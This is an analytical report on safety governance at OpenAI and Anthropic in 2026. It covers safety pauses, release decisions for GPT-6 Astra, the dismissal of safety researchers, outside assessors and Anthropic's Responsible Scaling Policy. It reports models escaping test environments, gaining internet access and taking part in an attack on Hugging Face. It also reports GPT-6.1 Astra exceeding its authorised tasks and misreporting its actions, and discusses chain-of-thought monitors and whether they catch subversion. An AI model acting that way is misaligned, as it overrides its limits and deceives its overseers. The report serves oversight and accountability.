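The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

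OpenAI announced these pauses in the company's name. Leadership probably ordered them, since the framework gives the chief executive the final decision and no committee is known to have demanded a pause. Altman and Brockman later cited the suspension as a safety decision that had set OpenAI back against its competitors, which also suggests that they saw it as leadership's decision. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they argued the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

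The pauses are good evidence that leadership will sometimes accept delays for safety. They are weaker evidence about the procedure, because the September pause followed an incident and the August one came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Whoever ended the pauses also had to decide what was safe enough without the revised framework, which was not yet available.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that staff should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would have applied much more directly to the questions staff faced in June and July. However, OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and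 was still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into fixed practice.

### Who classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical and released it

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company based this on further tests since its earlier warning that Astra might reach that level. Under the framework, SAG judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the group presumably made or endorsed this finding, though OpenAI announced it as its own.

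If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical without doing so, and argues that it was improvising the safeguards at the moment it needed them. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on tools and network access, stronger protection against model theft, and more monitoring.

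OpenAI could argue that it kept to the framework's wording. The framework requires it to have "specified" safeguards, and the company could say that it did this in its announcements about Astra, without waiting for a new edition. "Expect" is also weaker than a promise. But standards are set in advance so that people choose them before they know which product they will delay. OpenAI chose the Critical safeguards when Astra was nearly ready for release, so the people judging whether they were sufficient had a strong reason to say yes.

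Astra's release began within days. Under the written procedure, Altman or his delegate makes the release decision, on SAG's advice. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relays a TechCrunch report that the SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra's. This implies that the committee either approved the release or chose not to stop it, but there is no public record of a vote, SAG's recommendation or a signature. Christiano joined the committee after the release had begun, so he probably did not take part in the decision as a member.

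### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was held back because it fell short in staying within its authorised tasks and in telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that the model did better than earlier ones on what Jain called "laziness", meaning it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model is more useful, but may also be more inclined to bypass an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

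Jain explained the reasons for the decision but did not say who had made it. The safety teams may have recommended it to research leadership and the chief executive, SAG may have advised against release, or the SSC may have asked for another delay. The head of safety systems spoke for the company, which suggests that her teams' evidence was important but does not show that they had the power to stop the model.

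It is also uncertain whether the Preparedness Framework governed the decision. Neither of Jain's reasons is one of the three abilities it tracks, but the framework lists reliable obedience to instructions among the possible safeguards against a misaligned model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as its predecessor, its tendency to exceed its authority would have weakened the case that OpenAI could release it safely and given SAG good grounds to object.

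The decision counts in leadership's favour, because OpenAI gave up a planned product based on its own tests, before any customer had complained. It was a smaller sacrifice than holding back the first Astra would have been, because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra and the company was delaying an improvement rather than the whole product.

### Later rules and the Californian lawsuit

OpenAI wrote in November that the determinations from its new safety reviews "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the SSC. The 2025 framework is firmer because it sends every covered release to SAG. The new wording may only allow for minor cases that do not need SAG's attention. It could also mean that research managers decide which cases SAG sees, which would matter most for questions that seem routine at the time, as the one in July did.

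California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" matters because OpenAI needed better monitoring if staff missed the signs, but a different way of making decisions if someone with authority saw them and continued. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

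Bonta's office negotiated the 2025 conditions, but the claims CBS News describes in the lawsuit are based on public nuisance and unfair competition law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a company could be liable for publishing a procedure it does not follow, which could give voluntary documents such as the Preparedness Framework legal force. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The case could also force OpenAI to disclose who approved the restart on 7 July.

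Altman and Brockman have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that under their plan, companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

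OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores as a contribution to a common measure. The scores come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that the measure misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outside assessors working within OpenAI might eventually check such figures, though Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the assessors' access is too narrow.

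## Three dismissed safety researchers and the terms for outside assessors

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to work more closely with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. About six weeks later, it published the terms on which four outside organisations would examine its models, and the three researchers also objected to those terms. The two disputes are connected because outside assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look, and employees need to know what they are allowed to share.

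### The proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

Since late 2024 OpenAI has offered reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. People or other AI models can check these steps, called a chain of thought, for misbehaviour. If a model writes that the answers to its test are on another company's server and that it has found a password, a monitor can flag this before the model logs in. Monitorability is how well people can follow a model's reasoning to notice such misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers used the agents' written reasoning to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

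A model with a different architecture could do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, and it might also be more capable. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the writing of a paper that urged developers to preserve readable reasoning. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

A *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how this became a dispute inside OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing more opaque models that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen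 members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

The researchers wanted readable reasoning to be a requirement for every new model, so that research leadership could not trade it for better performance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave them little help, because most of its steps apply to models nearly ready for release, while a company has to choose an architecture before training. Balesni could therefore only try to persuade the people who had the right to decide.

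If only one company makes this promise, it may lose customers to a competitor that adopts the more capable design, and the opaque models would spread anyway. The proposal therefore called for an agreement between companies. But such an agreement would be hard to check, since architectures are among the secrets that AI companies guard most closely.

On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, called the reporting "confused". But he publicly shared part of the researchers' worry, expressing concern about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor.

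### METR's access and the leak inquiry

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The scope of the investigation caused friction. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs.

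Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Still, their report revealed how many agents had taken part in the attack and alarmed people well beyond the industry.

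Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Within weeks of The Information's article, OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him. Some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

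All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. The inquiry was harder because Greenblatt had written the first proposal on readable reasoning, he was helping METR investigate OpenAI, and OpenAI suspected him of leaking. A message from Korbak to Greenblatt could have been part of Korbak's assigned work, an argument about policy or an unauthorised disclosure, and the messages have been deleted, so they can't be used to determine which.

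### The reasons each researcher was given

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

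Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property. He and Korbak also said that OpenAI's leaders cited the pair's use of disappearing messages. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for such contacts, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

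Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, gave a different reason for her dismissal, saying OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her saying that she received this access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that it did not. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but did not explain what it did object to.

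Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement that OpenAI's research leaders published on 9 October. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. This is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was his communication with METR.

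### The letter of 8 October and the responses

The three researchers published a four-page letter the day before OpenAI's statement. They addressed it to members of OpenAI's board, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its public commitment to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with people in the field. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict other auditors.

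The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they had followed the working norms at the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. If this is true, they could reasonably have thought they had permission. OpenAI could answer that permission to talk to someone does not cover every subject or messaging app.

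OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three requests. Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that outsiders can learn little from this, because the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The wording also leaves room for disagreement. The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, without conditions. OpenAI's leaders wrote that doing so "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and did not say what the company would do if its competitors refused.

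*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, and no public reply from OpenAI is known.

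### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not disclosed which information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It may have good reasons, such as the researchers' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit or the sensitivity of the information. But without these details, outsiders cannot check its claim that the breach was serious enough to justify three dismissals.

The researchers have not shown that their views on safety were the cause of their dismissal. They were pressing for METR's access and for readable reasoning in the weeks before they were dismissed, but the leak inquiry took place at the same time, so the timing fits both explanations. OpenAI had also tolerated much public criticism from them. Balesni had written, while an employee, that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much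 of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to write it. This tolerance counts against the idea that OpenAI dismissed them simply for their opinions. It is weaker evidence against the idea that OpenAI dismissed them for their work with METR, which could affect what outsiders learned about the company.

Evidence about how OpenAI treated similar cases would help most. Its security staff also questioned other employees. If some of them had used Signal with outside researchers in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. If OpenAI had dismissed people who did the same thing but had never criticised the company, its account would be more convincing. It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule and some executives were glad of the chance to remove them.

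The dismissals can discourage other staff whichever explanation is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible because an employee who doesn't know which contact led to Korbak's dismissal can be safe only by avoiding all such contacts.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the 2024 exit terms

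OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report that an internal investigation preceded the dismissals but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

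Aschenbrenner later gave his own account in an interview, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets better against espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so. Before his dismissal, company representatives questioned him at length about his views on safety. He said the reason they gave for dismissing him was that he had shared a document on safety measures with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

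Both disputes were about contact with outsiders, which is an ordinary part of safety research. Researchers ask colleagues elsewhere to check their reasoning, and remove what they think is secret before sending a draft. If the company has not clearly defined what is secret, almost anyone who does this regularly will eventually share something that a manager could call confidential. Leadership then has wide discretion over whom to punish, even if it never uses it unfairly. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner which document was at issue, which let him argue publicly that it was harmless, but it seems to have been less specific with Korbak.

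His warning also shows that employees take a risk when they write to the board. The directors are the people who most need to hear about a security failure that management has neglected, but an employee who expects a reprimand for writing to them will probably let management decide what they hear.

Staff who left OpenAI in 2024 faced a different restriction. Their exit terms required silence and put their vested equity at risk. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company. Altman later wrote that OpenAI had removed these clauses in May 2024 so that people would feel comfortable raising concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Korbak, Balesni and Wang could publish their accounts within about a week of losing their jobs. Under the old terms,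 publishing could have cost them any equity they had earned.

### Internal warnings, resignations and open letters

Warning people inside the company is usually the best first step, because the warning reaches people who can act on it and reveals nothing to competitors. But those people can reject it. The House Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar in August.

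Resigning, as Leike and Kokotajlo did, gives a critic more freedom to speak but ends his access to the company's plans and leaves the remaining safety staff with one fewer ally. An open letter lets people object together while they keep their jobs.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn". VentureBeat lists the four principles they wanted AI companies to adopt:

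- companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism of their risks, or retaliate against such criticism;
- staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations;
- staff could discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets;
- companies would not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

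These principles would have helped in the 2026 dispute but would not have settled it. If the three researchers shared no secrets, the third principle would protect any public discussion they had of risks. If they did share secrets, the fourth would protect them only if they had tried other methods first. The second principle would have given them an approved way to reach an independent organisation without using Signal.

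"Pacing the Frontier", a letter from July 2026, had a much broader aim. Its signatories asked the US government to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Wang wrote that she was one of 1,386 signatories, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of the leading laboratories' staff. In September, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing development, without committing their companies to a particular speed. The letter may have contributed, but Amodei's essay also followed the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon.

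Former employees have also appealed to officials with legal power over OpenAI. In April 2025, nine of them joined more than 20 other experts in a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's restructuring, Fortune reported. Six months later, the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring only in return for the 20 concessions. The letter was one of several pressures, so its effect is uncertain. But the attorneys general could refuse consent to the restructuring, which none of the company's safety staff could do.

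### California's whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

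The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

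This protection is poorly suited to a dispute about research direction. An executive who favours an architecture with less readable reasoning has not yet created a specific danger, and no Californian law forbids such a design. Balesni would have a stronger case if OpenAI had promised readable reasoning in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then broken that promise, because he could report a violation of SB 53. He would also have a stronger case if he could point to a particular model that was already dangerous and that staff could no longer monitor.

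Protection under SB 53 also depends on who receives the disclosure. METR and Greenblatt are not on the law's list of recipients, so it would not protect a disclosure to either, however serious the danger. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify if the executive had authority over him and the subject met the law's threshold. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests have a much better claim to protection, since they described a current failure to people who could correct it.

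The rules of proof would favour an employee who gets past these obstacles. He has to show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. To do so, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

### From outside tests to embedded assessors

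Outside organisations had tested OpenAI's models for years, usually shortly before a release. The company gave them early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Such tests can reveal how a finished model responds to questions, but they reveal much less about what happened in training or whether executives followed their own rules.

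An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing such evaluators into AI laboratories in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access". That is a high standard, because an employee can search internal documents, follow colleagues' conversations and ask anyone a question.

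### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. The agreement gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The six can assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices and publish their conclusions without its approval.

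Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may publicly describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, except in certain categories, including architecture.

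METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower tiers. Outside groups on the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Groups on the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access well but its authority less well, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot send its inspectors away.

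### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo tests whether models deceive the people who control them, Transluce examines the quality of AI evaluations, and Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

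| Agreement | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Staff encouraged to share information, with some exceptions | No prior approval; narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI selects; others with its involvement | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
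| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None reported | None reported | No terms reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations after the main training | Six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | None reported | None reported | General findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

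The agreements still go well beyond what METR had in the summer, when three people spent at most 18 working days between them on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo's team of six will have about 500 working days over four months, and will see unreleased models, training data, evaluation results and the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour.

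None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. Transluce might come closest in a second assessment of about eight weeks, intended for early 2027, because OpenAI plans to show it how test results affect release decisions. Until then, the assessors will examine models, training and tests more than executives' decisions. They will not tell the board whether management's account of the risks is reliable, which is what Schuett wanted internal audit to do.

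Goodfire's role is the least like an independent audit. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but an assessor with such close commercial ties is poorly placed to reassure the public.

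### What employees may tell an assessor

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to additional employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's Slack.

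Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Requiring confirmation is sensible, because an assessor who published office rumours could do real damage, and Sutskever's memo against Altman contained second-hand claims that he had never checked. The arrangement lets Apollo check technical evidence with approved staff, but it does not give employees a confidential way to report on their managers. If an engineer outside the approved group wanted to tell Apollo that her manager had ignored a warning, OpenAI would learn that she had come forward before she could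 explain what happened. She might decide not to try after seeing the October dismissals.

Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI has said publicly that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other companies signed in September, according to ITPro. The accord requires independent assessments of safety controls, which is less than Altman had promised.

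OpenAI has some reason for caution. It had just suffered a leak about Astra, and METR now has people inside its competitor Anthropic. An assessor who learns both companies' secrets could accidentally reveal one company's methods to the other, even in a well-meant recommendation. That is a good reason to protect architectures and customer data, but it does not explain why assessors should be unable to ask an employee, in confidence, whether management followed the safety rules.

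Anthropic's agreement also excludes some details of model architecture, which Balesni and his colleagues wanted companies to make binding commitments about. If Anthropic adopted a design that made reasoning harder to read, METR might be unable to publish the details. Assessors can partly avoid this problem by testing the resulting model. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims, including one that the company's monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. If a new architecture made that reasoning unreadable, the test should show this without disclosing the design.

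## Anthropic: safety researchers as company leaders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements there about AI safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and wrote most of its charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he resigned from OpenAI.

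The founders set both Anthropic's commercial aims and its safety rules, so an employee who wants more time for tests has to persuade executives who have probably made similar arguments themselves. In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic described a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Leaders who believe this have a reason to invest in both, but may be slow to notice when the two conflict.

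### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it has revised eight times since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could help make new weapons of this kind, which would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The third covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work. The fourth covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research.

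Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it sells and the riskiest ones it uses internally. The company's own experts assess the models and draft the report, including a view on whether any model has crossed a threshold. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release.

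| | Risk Reports and releases | Changes to the RSP | Outside review of Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides with the RSO | Proposes with the RSO | Can trigger one in some cases by finding a report heavily redacted |
| RSO | Decides with the chief executive | Proposes with the chief executive | Same power as the chief executive |
| Board | Normally learns of the decision afterwards | Approves | Same power, and advises on the choice of reviewers |
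| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Normally learns of the decision afterwards | Advises the board | Can request one at any time, and approves the reviewers |

The board and the Trust have a larger role when Anthropic justifies a decision by pointing to its competitors. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, for example, Anthropic might argue that releasing it would add little risk because a competitor's model already gives the same help. If this argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax the requirements for its own models in such a case, but leaves that judgement to OpenAI. Anthropic's rule is stricter, but its policy does not define "major role", so the chief executive and the RSO could avoid the extra vote by relying mainly on other arguments.

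The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Since both must approve a release, either could probably hold it up. But the RSO is an employee, and the policy doesn't protect them from dismissal. Fama and Jensen thought such protection was important for managers who have to check their colleagues.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. Observer reports that he also oversees the development of Anthropic's models, so he would be helping to judge whether models he had supervised are safe enough. As a co-founder, he is harder to dismiss than an ordinary safety manager, and he knows the models well, but he also has a stake in their success.

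### How staff report violations

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the RSP can report it anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO, a board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the board quarterly on all reports, substantiated or not. It must tell the board promptly about any confirmed violation that creates a material safety risk.

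The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, which OpenAI's old exit terms could do. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally about a possible violation, according to its log of changes to the policy. This helps employees who are unsure whether a rule applies and do not want to accuse anyone.

These channels deal with violations of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy is too weak, or that Anthropic should not be building a particular model, has no violation to report. Staff also have less to report each time the company replaces a requirement with a goal.

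When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It also found that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that some were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin.

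Both changes had reasonable grounds. Testing every three months had left teams less time to improve their methods, and nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing the lapses. Still, it broke some of its rules, decided that this had done little harm, and then relaxed them. It now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

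### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give people without a financial stake in Anthropic some power over it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Under the original plan, they would choose one of five directors at first, then two and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). According to Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the Trust can elect a majority of the board.

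NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do so, or persuade the existing ones. The Trust also only advises the board on changes to the RSP. But in April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required Anthropic to brief it regularly.

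The founders also have control through a company called Founder LLC, which holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each of the seven founders has one vote in the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide how it votes. Amodei therefore cannot control the founders' votes alone, which gives him less formal power than a founder with a personal majority. But the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and a shared belief in Anthropic's strategy may make four of them unlikely to vote against him.

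The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. The founders' votes also make a hostile takeover almost impossible. Fama and Jensen expected takeovers to work as a last resort when a company's board fails. Anthropic lacks that last resort, so more depends on the Trust. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at overseeing risk in general, but they will probably need Anthropic's staff to explain the technical evidence.

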